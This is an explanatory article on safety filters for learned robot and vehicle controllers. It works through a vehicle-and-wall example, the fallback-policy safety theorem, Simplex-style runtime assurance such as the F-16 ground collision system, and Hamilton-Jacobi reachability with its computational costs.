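# Safety filters for black-box learned policies: robust model predictive control, control barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

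## What is a safety filter?

A safety filter is software that sits between a controller and the machine it drives. It checks each action the controller proposes and changes it, ideally as little as possible, only if the machine could no longer avoid an accident after taking it. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, describe it as an automatic process that monitors a system while it runs and modifies its intended action when a catastrophic failure would otherwise become possible.

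The US Air Force already uses a similar system with human pilots. Software in many of its F-16s pulls the aircraft up before it can hit the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page, the software has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

Much current research concerns controllers that learn. A neural network can learn to drive or park well by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. But neither the training nor an inspection of the network's internal numbers proves that it will never steer into a wall. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, combined four such networks to park a simulated car among obstacles. The unfiltered car crashed in the runs they illustrate. With their filter, it had no collisions in 100 test scenarios at either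 of the two planning lengths they tried.

### State, action, disturbance and policy

The vocabulary comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems over time. The state, written x, is a list of numbers that, together with future actions and disturbances, is enough to predict how the system moves. A car's state must include its speed as well as its position, because a parked car and one passing the same spot at motorway speed will be in very different places a second later.

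The action, u, is what the controller can set at each instant, such as a motor torque or a steering angle. The set U contains the actions within the limits of the actuators, such as motors and brakes, that carry them out. The disturbance, w, covers any other influence on the system that the model leaves out, such as wind, a worn motor or modelling error. The dynamics describe how the state, x, changes under the action and the disturbance. In continuous time, they give the state's rate of change, ẋ = f(x, u, w). In discrete time, they give the next state from the current state, action and disturbance.

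Engineers can either give the disturbance a probability distribution and accept a small chance of failure, or assume only that it stays within a known bounded set and require safety against everything in that set. Hsu and colleagues consider a probabilistic guarantee suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where a rare mishap may be tolerable, but less suitable for autonomous driving, where rare extreme events are often the ones that matter. Safety filters usually use the bounded, worst-case approach.

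A policy is a rule that turns the state, or sensor readings, into an action. When a policy is a black box, the filter receives only its actions and does not inspect or rely on its inner workings.

### A vehicle and a wall

A problem with two numbers in its state is enough to show the main difficulty. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, use it as their example. A vehicle drives straight at a wall. Its state consists of the gap p to the wall, in metres, and the closing speed v, in metres per second. Its action u is its acceleration towards the wall, anywhere from −5 m/s² (full braking) to +5 m/s²:

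ṗ = −v,  v̇ = u,  −5 ≤ u ≤ 5.

The only failure is p below zero. Coming to rest with the bumper against the wall, at p = 0, is allowed.

Suppose the vehicle closes at 10 m/s. Full braking takes 5 m/s off its speed every second, so it needs two seconds to stop. Its average speed over those two seconds is 5 m/s, so it covers 10 m. The same reasoning for any closing speed gives a stopping distance of

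v² / (2 × 5) = v² / 10.

At 8 m from the wall and moving toward it at 10 m/s, the vehicle has not yet failed, but no policy can prevent the collision. It needs 10 m to stop, so even under full braking it reaches the wall after about 1.1 seconds, still moving at about 4.5 m/s.

The most obvious filter design, which rejects any action that leads to a failure at the next step, can intervene too late. For example, suppose a vehicle travels at 10 m/s and needs 10 m to stop, but its policy never brakes. With steps of a tenth of a second, each step closes one metre, so the filter accepts the policy's action whenever the gap is at least a metre. When it first rejects one, the vehicle has been too close to stop for about a second, and there is no acceptable action left to substitute.

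A longer look-ahead still fails at higher speeds. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so at 20 m/s it is 40 m. If the vehicle is 39 m from the wall at that speed, two seconds of full braking leave it 9 m away and still moving at 10 m/s. A two-second check finds no failure, although a crash is already certain. A fixed buffer does not help either, because the vehicle cannot obey a rule to stay at least 5 m away if it reaches 5 m with any speed towards the wall.

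The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, also uses the figure of 5 m/s². It defines an "imminent collision risk" as a situation in which braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid a collision. The regulation uses the figure as a threshold for emergency manoeuvres, whereas in the wall problem it is the maximum deceleration the brakes can produce.

### Constraint set and safe set

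The constraint set, X, contains every state that is not itself a failure, which in this example means every state with p ≥ 0. A safe set is a subset of X that the system can stay in forever if the right allowed actions are chosen. The state with an 8 m gap and a closing speed of 10 m/s is in X but not in any safe set.

In robotics, such states are called inevitable collision states. The paper *Inevitable collision states* defined them as states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows, given how both the system and the obstacles move. How common they are depends on the machine. A heavier or faster vehicle needs more room to stop, so more of its states are of this kind. In Jun and Joa's parking simulation, the car's speed matches the command after a single step of 0.1 seconds and never exceeds 3 m/s, so the car can always stop within 0.3 m and hardly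 any states make a collision inevitable. This probably helps explain why their filter did so well while looking only one or two seconds ahead.

A set S of states is control invariant if, for every starting state in S, there is a sequence of allowed actions that keeps the state in S at all later times. A safe set is a control-invariant set that lies inside the constraint set. The definition requires only that such actions exist, whether or not the policy would choose them.

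For the wall, the states from which the vehicle can still stop in time are

p ≥ v² / 10 when it is closing, and p ≥ 0 when it stands still or moves away.

This set is control invariant because a vehicle inside it can stay inside by braking fully until it stops and then remaining stationary. The spare distance, p − v²/10, is the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. Under full braking, the gap shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance shrinks at rate (2v/10) × 5, which is also v. The spare distance therefore stays constant, so if it is zero or more when braking begins, it remains so until the vehicle stops. Every state outside the set leads to a crash whatever allowed actions the vehicle takes, so this is also the largest safe set, called the maximal safe set.

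There are many smaller safe sets, but they are often useless. One contains only the states that are stationary and not in the wall. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot can stay in a set of this kind by never moving. A more practical example is p ≥ v²/5, the set a cautious engineer would get by counting on only half the braking power. This set is safe, but it requires 20 m of room at 10 m/s, when 10 m would be enough. A filter that uses a small safe set overrides the policy in many states where there was no danger, so much of the effort in the field goes into finding large ones.

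Disturbances shrink the safe set. If a tailwind or a slope can push the vehicle towards the wall at up to 1 m/s², the guaranteed braking deceleration is only 4 m/s², and the stopping distance from 10 m/s rises from 10 m to 12.5 m. A robust safe set is one in which the controller can keep the vehicle despite any disturbance within the assumed bound. For a vehicle approaching the wall, this set is p ≥ v²/8.

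Each safe set comes with a fallback policy, a controller that keeps the system safe from every state in the set. In the wall example, the fallback is to brake fully until stopped and then stay put. The fallback may be crude, since it does not have to perform the task, and it may never be used. Hess and colleagues simulate the simplest filter that can be built from these parts, which passes the policy's action through inside the maximal safe set and switches to the fallback at the edge. Their vehicle starts 8 m from the wall at 6 m/s, under a policy that never brakes. The stopping distance at that speed is 3.6 m, so the filter does not intervene for the first 4.4 m, about 0.7 seconds. It then brakes at full force, and the vehicle comes to rest at the wall.

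### The ideal filter

A filter should also interfere as little as it can. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, state what the best conceivable filter would do. Write u_prop(t) for the action the policy proposes at time t. For a system with known dynamics and no disturbance, the ideal filter picks the whole future course of actions u(t) so as to

minimise ∫₀^∞ ‖u(t) − u_prop(t)‖ dt

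subject to x(0) = x₀, and, for all t ≥ 0: ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), u(t) ∈ U, x(t) ∈ X.

The integral adds up the difference between the applied and the proposed action over all time. The conditions require the motion to follow the dynamics from the starting state x₀, every action to stay within the actuator limits, and the state to always remain in the constraint set.

Wabersich and colleagues give three reasons why a filter can rarely solve this problem in practice. One is that the integral depends on future proposals, but the filter has access only to the current one, because a learned policy, a human driver or a program that explores at random produces its proposals as it goes along.

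Their simulation of an inverted pendulum, a weighted rod that a motor at its base must keep upright, shows how much this matters. For six seconds the proposals switched between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other every two seconds, and then a gentle stabilising controller took over. Filters given only the current proposal had to keep intervening. The researchers then solved the ideal problem approximately, with the entire sequence of proposals available in advance. That filter overrode the proposals at the start to steer the pendulum to a state from which the rest of the sequence was safe, and it changed nothing from 1.8 seconds onwards. Its total deviation was far below that of every practical filter, including one that used a close approximation of the maximal safe set. Making the smallest possible change at each instant, as practical filters approximately do, therefore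 does not minimise the total change.

Another obstacle is that no filter can keep the system safe from some starting states. If a vehicle is 8 m from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s, no sequence of actions meets the conditions, so the minimisation has no solution. A filter can therefore guarantee safety only for starting states inside a safe set.

The total may also be infinite. If a policy proposes +5 m/s² towards the wall forever, any sequence of actions close enough to those proposals for the integral to be finite will eventually send the vehicle into the wall. Every safe sequence therefore has an infinite total, so the formula cannot rank them. Integrating deviations over a finite period avoids this problem.

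Practical filters replace the single decision about the whole future with a small one at each instant: whether the system, after this action, can still remain in a safe set. The three main methods differ in how they represent that set, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, explain:

- Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the maximal safe set in advance, by working backwards from the failure states.
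- A control barrier function describes a safe set by a formula that is zero or more inside it, and the filter corrects any action that would make the value fall too fast.
- A predictive safety filter, which borrows its machinery from model predictive control, searches during operation for a backup plan that begins with the proposed action and ends in a small safe set known beforehand.

### What the filter needs to know

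None of these methods requires knowledge of the policy, because the safe set and the fallback depend only on the machine and its surroundings. Hsu and colleagues add that the designer can also design the filter without considering the task. The filter does need four other things, and an error in any of them can invalidate the guarantee.

A safety filter needs a definition of failure. If its constraint set includes only a wall, it will let the vehicle hit a pedestrian standing in front of the wall. Hess and colleagues stress that finding the hazards is a separate job that must come before the filter.

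A safety filter needs a model of the dynamics, a bound on the model's error, and the true actuator limits. If the filter is designed for braking at 5 m/s² but the brakes deliver only 3 m/s² on a wet road, a vehicle that starts its emergency stop at 10 m/s, 10 m from a wall, hits the wall at about 6 m/s.

Finally, the filter needs the current state. If the sensor overestimates the gap by one metre, the same stop begins 9 m from the wall and the vehicle hits it at about 3 m/s, even with perfect brakes. Wabersich et al. and Hess et al. both assume that the filter can measure the state directly, which is not possible in a vehicle that detects the wall only through a camera.

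## Why does a filter work for a policy nobody can inspect?

A filter can protect a machine from any policy because the filter's guarantee depends on a different controller, the fallback policy. Before each action, the filter checks that the fallback could still keep the machine safe afterwards.

### Monitor, fallback and intervention

Hsu and colleagues find the same three parts in every safety filter:

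- The fallback policy, written π_f(x), is full braking in the example of the vehicle and the wall.
- The monitor, Δ(x, u), assigns a number to an action u proposed in state x. If the number is zero or more, the fallback can still keep the system safe from wherever the action leads.
- The intervention rule determines which action reaches the actuators when the monitor rejects the proposal.

Suppose the filter works in steps of a tenth of a second, and the vehicle is 12 m from the wall, closing at 10 m/s, when the policy proposes full acceleration. One step later the vehicle would be 10.975 m away at 10.5 m/s, with a stopping distance of 11.025 m. The monitor rejects the action because the vehicle would need 5 cm more than it had to stop. The filter brakes instead, and the vehicle can still stop with 2 m to spare.

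A monitor can check whether the next state is in a safe set that engineers computed beforehand, or it can simulate the fallback from that state and check whether it ends somewhere safe. To intervene, the filter can switch to the fallback or search for the nearest acceptable action. The monitor must never accept an unsafe action, though it may reject some safe ones.

### The general theorem

Let S_f be the set of states from which the fallback avoids failure forever under any disturbance within the bound W, so no state in S_f is a failure. If the fallback acts for one step from a state in S_f, the next state is also in S_f, because continuing the fallback from there still avoids failure forever.

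The filter has to meet two conditions:

1. Δ(x, u) ≥ 0 only if f(x, u, w) is in S_f for every w in W.
2. At every step, the filter applies either an action with Δ(x, u) ≥ 0 or the fallback action π_f(x).

The theorem states that if the starting state x₀ is in S_f, the system never fails, whatever the policy proposes.

The proof is by induction. The starting state is in S_f by assumption. Suppose the state x_k at step k is in S_f. If the filter applies an action that the monitor accepted, condition 1 puts the next state in S_f for every possible disturbance. If the filter applies the fallback action, the next state is in S_f because the fallback always keeps the state in that set. Either way x_{k+1} is in S_f, so every later state is too, and none of them is a failure.

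Hsu and colleagues word condition 2 differently, requiring the filter to choose an acceptable action whenever the monitor accepts the fallback's own action. Their wording doesn't cover the case where the fallback is safe but an overcautious monitor rejects its action. In that case, condition 2 lets the filter apply the fallback anyway.

The proof assumes nothing about where the proposed actions come from, so the source may be a half-trained neural network, a random number generator or an attacker trying to cause a crash. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that verifying safety becomes no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller.

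Even the fallback can be a black box if the monitor checks its plans. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters in which an unverified controller, such as a neural network, proposes a complete escape route at each step. The monitor simulates the route and accepts it only if it ends in a known safe set. If the controller later fails to find a new route, the system follows the last one that passed.

### Early switching architectures

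Engineers used this reasoning before they needed to guard against neural networks. Wabersich and colleagues credit the switching mechanism to a 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan on the Simplex architecture, which was meant to allow safe upgrades to control software while the system was running. In 2001 Lui Sha set out the idea more broadly in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes the system as switching between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one, which keeps the safety of the first and adds the features of the second.

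In aviation, the same approach is called runtime assurance. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system treats the pilot as the black-box policy. Its fallback is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up. The monitor projects the path this manoeuvre would follow, and the system takes over when that path comes within a buffer of the terrain on its map.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

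The designers also had to keep the system from intervening too early. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

The standards body ASTM has since published F3269, a standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. The original version was based on the Simplex switch, and a second version allows other kinds of filter.

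### Nagumo's theorem and the switching filter

The induction proof works in time steps. Continuous time has no next state to test, but a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942 can replace the induction.

Describe a set S by a smooth function h that is positive inside S, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest, and the theorem requires that it is not zero anywhere on the boundary. Let the fallback control the system, so that ẋ = f(x, π_f(x)). Then the state can never leave S if and only if

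∇h(x) · f(x, π_f(x)) ≥ 0 at every point x on the boundary.

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. On the boundary, the gradient points straight into the set and f gives the direction of motion, so the condition requires the motion there to point inward or run along the boundary.

For the vehicle closing on the wall, h can be the spare distance, p − v²/10. Its rate of change is

ḣ = −v − (v/5)u = −v(1 + u/5).

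Under full braking (u = −5), this is zero and the vehicle's state moves along the boundary. Under any gentler braking, it is negative and the state crosses into the region where a crash is certain.

The theorem justifies the simple switching filter described earlier, for any set S that the fallback can hold:

- if x is on the boundary of S, or the proposed action is outside the actuator limits, apply π_f(x);
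- otherwise, apply the proposed action.

In continuous time, the state cannot leave S without first reaching the boundary, where the fallback keeps it from going further. Hess and colleagues treat this switching filter as the general concept and more elaborate designs as refinements of it. Wabersich and colleagues note that Nagumo's theorem has no general counterpart in discrete time. There, the state can jump from inside S to outside in one step without landing on the boundary, so a discrete-time filter has to test the next state, as the monitor does in the induction proof, or switch a little before the boundary.

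### Chattering

A switching filter can flip rapidly between policy and fallback. For example, the robust safe set for the wall, p ≥ v²/8, allows for a tailwind or slope of up to 1 m/s². If the policy always proposes full acceleration on a calm day, the filter brakes fully when the vehicle reaches the boundary. With no tailwind, the vehicle slows faster than in the worst case, so the margin p − v²/8 grows at a rate of v/4. The vehicle is then inside the set, and the filter returns control to the policy. Full acceleration shrinks the margin at 9v/4, nine times as fast as braking increased it, so the vehicle is back at the boundary almost at once.

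The filter therefore brakes 90% of the time and accelerates the other 10%. Its deceleration averages 4 m/s², exactly the amount needed to follow the boundary. A steady command of −4 m/s² would have had the same effect without the jolts.

In theory, an ideal switch could flip infinitely often in a finite time, and the filter's mathematics would no longer hold. Wabersich and colleagues avoid this by keeping the fallback on for a short interval once it starts. With an interval of a hundredth of a second, the vehicle would still go through about 90 cycles per second. A much longer interval reduces the switching, but the filter may then rarely use the policy's actions.

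They built such a filter for their simulated pendulum, using an ordinary stabilising controller as the fallback and an interval of a hundredth of a second. The filter kept the pendulum safe, but the motor's torque chattered. The safe set was also small, and by its formula covered only about a sixth of the permitted combinations of angle and speed.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, chattering can wear out actuators, interrupt other onboard components and make the ride unpleasant. One remedy is to blend the policy's action with the fallback's near the boundary. Another is to latch the fallback, keeping it on until a separate release condition holds. The F-16 system does this, holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Control barrier functions avoid the problem by limiting how fast the state may approach the boundary.

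### The perfect filter

The theorem guarantees that the machine will be safe, but not that it will do anything useful. A filter that always applied the fallback would satisfy the theorem. How much performance a filter can preserve depends on the size of its safe set.

Let S* be the maximal safe set, and let U_safe(x) be the set of allowed actions at state x that keep the next state in S* for every disturbance within the bound. Hsu and colleagues call a filter perfect, or least restrictive, if it leaves every action in U_safe(x) unchanged and replaces every other action with one from U_safe(x).

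Such a filter never rules out the best safe policy. A policy that is guaranteed never to fail can only use actions in U_safe(x), because any other action could take the system to a state from which safety can no longer be guaranteed. The filter leaves those actions unchanged, so the best safe policy performs equally well with or without it. No filtered policy can do better than the best safe policy, because every filtered policy is itself safe. One team can therefore design the filter without knowing the task while another designs the policy without considering safety.

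In the wall problem, suppose the task is to start from rest 40 m away and stop at the wall as quickly as possible. The fastest way is to accelerate fully for 20 m and then brake fully for 20 m, which takes about 5.7 seconds. With a perfect filter, a policy that always proposes full acceleration achieves this time, because the filter starts braking at the last possible moment. If the filter instead uses the smaller safe set p ≥ v²/5, no policy can finish in less than about 6.9 seconds.

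Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove a version of this result for policies that learn with the filter in place. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible score in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best policy that never fails. The proof needs several premises:

- Every training run starts inside the maximal safe set.
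- The dynamics and the rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists, and it does not change over time either.
- The policy runs with the same filter after training.

The last premise matters because unsafe proposals have no bad consequences during training, so a policy may learn to rely on the filter's corrections. Such a policy would crash without them, as the full-acceleration policy would at the wall.

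The hardest premise to meet is the existence of a perfect filter, which Hsu and colleagues say is intractable to compute for most robots of practical interest. The result also concerns only the best attainable performance, so a policy designed without the filter in mind may still perform badly when the filter keeps overriding it.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The theorem applies to a real machine only if the filter is installed and used in the way the proof assumes.

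The theorem's guarantee holds only if every action passes through the filter. The F-16 system has saved lives, but it lacks this guarantee because it allows exceptions by design. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and the system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could itself cause an accident.

The filter must also produce its output within the control cycle, the time between one action and the next. If a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s keeps accelerating fully for an extra tenth of a second because the output is late, it loses about 2 m of spare distance. The monitor must allow for any such delay.

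The system must also start in a state from which the fallback works, and the easiest way to ensure this is to start from a standstill. Hsu and colleagues apply the theorem to a robot exploring an unmapped building. The robot starts at rest in space known to be free and rejects any action that would prevent it from stopping within known free space.

Finally, the definition of failure must be complete. Hess and colleagues argue that this is not feasible in open environments such as public roads, where designers cannot list every situation in advance. The filter must also consider all the failures together. Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft with one safety system to avoid the ground and another to keep within a permitted area. Each may have a valid escape manoeuvre, but if both dangers arise at once, avoiding the ground may take the aircraft out of the area. The filter can guarantee both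 kinds of safety together only if there is always an action that satisfies both.

### An unknown policy and unknown dynamics

The theorem holds for every policy, but only if the model f and its disturbance bound W cover the real machine's dynamics. Both cases of the induction proof use f to conclude that the next state is in S_f. If the machine can move in a way that f does not allow for any w in W, the next state may be outside S_f, even when the filter applies the fallback.

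One example is the wet road described earlier, where the brakes are weaker than the model assumes. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha make the same distinction for the Simplex architecture. It copes well with faulty software, but a physical failure can change the system's dynamics, and the original design may not work for the damaged system. Their RSimplex architecture adds fault-tolerant control to handle physical failures.

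Engineers can always widen the disturbance bound until it covers the real machine, but this shrinks the safe set. In the wall example, once the bound exceeds 5 m/s², the disturbance can overpower the brakes and no state is safe.

An error in the model also makes safety depend on the policy again. If the bound holds only in the conditions that engineers tested, the filter guarantees safety only while the policy keeps the system within those conditions, and a black-box policy gives no assurance that it will.

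## How does Hamilton-Jacobi reachability find the largest safe set?

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability normally computes the maximal safe set before the machine starts. The calculation begins with the failure states and works backwards in time to find every state from which the worst disturbance makes failure unavoidable. The remaining states form the maximal safe set. The calculation also yields a fallback policy that avoids failure from every state in that set.

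### A game against the disturbance

The method treats safety as a game in which the controller chooses actions to avoid failure and an adversary chooses the disturbance, within its assumed bound, to cause failure. If the controller can avoid failure against the worst possible adversary, it can also do so under any real disturbance within the bound, such as wind.

This game is awkward to compute with because it has only two outcomes, failure or no failure. Hsu and colleagues credit the solution to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. Isaacs showed that the players can compete over a number instead. In a chase, that number is the closest distance the two players reach, which the pursuer tries to minimize and the evader tries to maximize. If it falls below the capture radius, the pursuer also wins the original game. The best strategies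 for the distance game are also best for the original game.

For a safety filter, the number is a safety margin g(x), which is negative in failure states and zero or more everywhere else. A common choice is the distance to the nearest failure state. In the wall example, g is the gap p.

The value function, V(x), is the smallest margin from state x onward if the controller does its best and the disturbance is as harmful as possible. The controller can avoid failure forever if V(x) is zero or more, but the disturbance can force a failure if V(x) is negative. The maximal safe set is therefore exactly the states with V(x) ≥ 0.

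The largest safe set depends on what the controller and the disturbance each know about the other's actions. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lets the disturbance respond to the controller's current action, but not to its future ones. The guarantee has to cover every possible disturbance, including the one that happens to be worst for the chosen action, even though real disturbances do not respond to anything.

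### Working backwards in time

In discrete time, the value function follows from a recursion known as the Isaacs equation. Let K be the last time step considered. Then

V_K(x) = g(x),

V_k(x) = min { g(x), max over u in U of min over w in W of V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) }.

V_k(x) is the smallest margin between step k and step K. It equals the smaller of the margin at step k and the largest margin the controller can guarantee from step k+1 onwards.

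A computer solves the recursion by backward induction:

1. It lays a grid over the states and stores the margin g at every grid point.
2. At each point, it tries the allowed actions. For each action it finds the disturbance that leads to the lowest stored value, and it then keeps the action with the best of these worst cases. The next state usually falls between grid points, so the computer estimates its value from the points around it.
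3. It replaces the stored value with the result of step 2 or the present margin, whichever is smaller.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

Each pass extends the horizon by one time step, and the values can only fall or stay the same. The table shows the values over successive passes for two states in the wall example where the vehicle approaches the wall at 10 m/s, with no disturbance and half-second time steps.

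| Seconds ahead | Value with an 8 m gap | Value with a 12 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 3.625 | 7.625 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | −1.375 | 2.625 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | −2 | 2 |

In the first half second, the vehicle covers 4.375 m even under full braking, which leaves 3.625 m of the 8 m gap. It stops after two seconds, so looking further ahead doesn't change the value. The final value of −2 means that the vehicle needed 2 m more than the 8 m gap to stop.

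With only one second of look-ahead, the 8 m state still has a positive value, so a value function computed over a short period guarantees safety only for that period.

### The continuous-time equation

As the time step shrinks towards zero, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

0 = min { g(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u in U of min over w in W of ∇V(x, t) · f(x, u, w) },

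with V(x, T) = g(x) at the final time T.

The term ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes because the state moves, and ∂V/∂t is the rate at which it changes because less time remains. Both expressions in the braces are nonnegative, and at least one is zero. If the first is zero, the smallest margin is the present one. If the second is zero, V stays constant while both players make their best choices.

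V often has kinks, for example where passing an obstacle on the left or on the right is equally good. Mathematicians therefore use a viscosity solution, a weaker kind of solution that does not need a gradient at every point.

If T is far enough away, V no longer depends on time and ∂V/∂t is zero. Wabersich and colleagues note that the remaining equation can have more than one solution. For example, the constant V = −1 satisfies it wherever the margin is zero or more, but this solution would classify every state as unsafe. Solvers avoid this problem by keeping T finite or by discounting the distant future.

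For the wall without a disturbance, the solution is

V = p − v²/10 when the vehicle is closing, and V = p when it stands still or moves away.

This is the spare distance from the earlier calculations. Full braking keeps it constant, as the equation requires.

If a disturbance can remove up to 1 m/s² of braking, the solution for a closing vehicle becomes V = p − v²/8, which matches the robust safe set found earlier.

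### The least restrictive filter

With the value function stored, the filter needs only a short rule. In discrete time, it is:

- if min over w in W of V(f(x, u_prop, w)) ≥ 0, apply the proposed action u_prop;
- otherwise, apply the action u that makes min over w in W of V(f(x, u, w)) as large as possible.

The expression in the first line is the general theorem's monitor, and the rule in the second line is its fallback policy. Because the monitor uses the maximal safe set, this is the perfect, or least restrictive, filter described earlier.

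If a policy drives the vehicle towards the wall at a steady 10 m/s, the continuous-time version of the filter does nothing until the gap is 10 m, then brakes fully, and the vehicle stops at the wall. With the disturbance included, the filter starts braking at 12.5 m.

The fallback brakes as hard as possible because it chooses the action that maximizes ∇V · f. In many machines, the action enters the dynamics linearly, so ∇V · f is also linear in the action and is largest at one end of the allowed range. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, show this with a simulated rocket that has to reach a landing zone within one second. The controller from the value function always used the maximum thrust in each direction, and switching to it at the last moment made the motion jerky. A filter using the same value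 function can act more smoothly by choosing the acceptable action closest to the proposed one.

A filter that waits until the last moment to intervene can also easily act too late. In the same simulation, the rocket under the least restrictive filter ended slightly outside the landing zone. Borquez and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's time steps, which sometimes delayed the switch to the safe controller.

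### What the calculation assumes

Like every safety filter, this one needs a complete definition of failure, known dynamics, a bound on the disturbance, the true actuator limits and the current state. The calculation adds some requirements of its own:

- Bansal and colleagues require the dynamics f to be bounded and continuous, and a small change in the state may change the motion only in proportion.
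- The actuators must be able to deliver everything the set U promises, because the calculation leaves no braking power in reserve.
- The failure states must not change after the calculation. The method can handle a moving obstacle if the designer knows its path in advance or includes its position in the state.
- The filter must know every state variable at run time, because it looks up the value by state.

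A stored value function becomes unreliable when any of these conditions changes, for example when a vehicle enters a street with different obstacles. Wabersich and colleagues describe a navigation system for unknown environments that treats unexplored space as an obstacle and updates its safe set as the vehicle sees more. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) recompute the whole value function while the machine runs, which is possible only for small problems.

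### Numerical error

The values on a grid are approximate. If a state's computed value is slightly too high, the filter may accept an unsafe state.

The usual remedy is to add a buffer ε, so that the filter treats a state as safe only if V(x) ≥ ε. The states that meet this condition also form a control-invariant set. With a buffer of 0.5 m in the wall example, the filter starts braking at 10.5 m instead of 10 m, and the vehicle stops half a metre from the wall. If the computed value never exceeds the true value by more than ε, every state that passes the test is safe.

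Wabersich and colleagues used a buffer of 0.02 for their pendulum, whose angle had to stay within 0.3 radians. Their grid had 101 × 201 points, and a standard laptop took about a minute to compute the value function.

The size of the error is harder to estimate. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with hj_reachability, a widely used software library, on a chase between two vehicles with four state variables. With the default settings, their set of unsafe states was 7.1–7.5% smaller than the library's. The programs smoothed the gradients differently and used different assumptions about values beyond the edge of the grid. When these choices matched, the sizes agreed to within 0.6%. The original gap shows how much a seemingly minor setting can move the boundary of the safe set, though the later agreement does not show that either program is correct.

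### The cost of a grid

The main weakness of the method is the size of the grid. With 100 grid points for each state variable and four bytes per cell, a grid for two variables has 10⁴ cells and needs 40 kilobytes of memory. A grid for six variables has 10¹² cells and needs 4 terabytes, and a grid for twelve has 10²⁴ cells and needs 4 trillion terabytes.

Systems with twelve variables are fairly common. A quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, needs three variables each for its position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation.

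In practice, the limit is about six variables. Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022) describe a software library in *OptimizedDP* that solves problems of up to that size, which they consider the practical limit for a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. That much memory holds about 8 billion four-byte numbers, enough for about 45 grid points per variable with six variables but only 26 with seven, even if the program stores nothing else. According to Bui and colleagues, an older and slower toolbox could not handle more than four variables. It stored intermediate results for the entire grid, while their library computes each cell's new value directly.

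Faster hardware has reduced solve times more than it has increased the size of problem that can be solved. On a single workstation graphics card, Weekly and Bayen solved a chase problem with three state variables in 9 milliseconds with 51 grid points per variable and 102 milliseconds with 101. The finer grid has almost eight times as many cells and needs shorter time steps. A problem with four variables took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable and 222 milliseconds with 51.

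These times are short enough to recompute a coarse value function many times per second, for example when the wind changes. But computation time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Weekly and Bayen recommend other methods when there are more than four.

### Decomposition, simpler models and warm starts

Splitting the system into smaller ones can avoid the need for a large grid. If a problem with six variables separates into two groups of three, two grids with a million cells each can replace one with a trillion. Bansal and colleagues describe a decomposition method that can give exact results even when the groups share some states, actions or disturbances. Researchers have used it for quadrotor models with six and ten state variables.

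Many systems do not separate so neatly, but the designer can treat a variable from one group as a disturbance in the other. For example, a calculation of a drone's forward motion might assume that the drone's tilt always takes the worst value in its range, instead of tracking it. The resulting set is still safe but smaller than necessary, because the real tilt cannot jump from one extreme to the other.

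FaSTrack, another method that Bansal and colleagues describe, combines a simple model with a detailed one. The planner uses the simple model to find a path quickly. Beforehand, a reachability calculation finds the farthest the real vehicle can stray from such a path under the worst disturbance, and the planner keeps at least that far from obstacles. The method has been demonstrated in simulation with a ten-variable model of a quadrotor.

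Warm starting reduces computation time but not memory use. It starts the backward induction from a value function the designer already has, such as one for slightly better brakes, instead of from the margin g. If the old values are close to the new ones, the induction takes fewer passes.

The induction converges down to the correct solution if its starting values are nowhere below the true values, but it may stop at an overly cautious solution if they are too low. In an extreme case, if it started from V = −1 everywhere, it would leave the value unchanged wherever the margin is zero or more. An overly cautious solution can make the filter intervene unnecessarily, but once the values have stopped changing, it does not label an unsafe state as safe.

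### Neural solvers

A neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V can replace the grid. In DeepReach, the original version of this approach, training adjusts the network until its output nearly satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at many sampled states. The memory the network needs depends on how complicated the value function is, not directly on the number of grid cells. Borquez and colleagues trained such a network for their six-variable rocket in about two hours on one graphics card.

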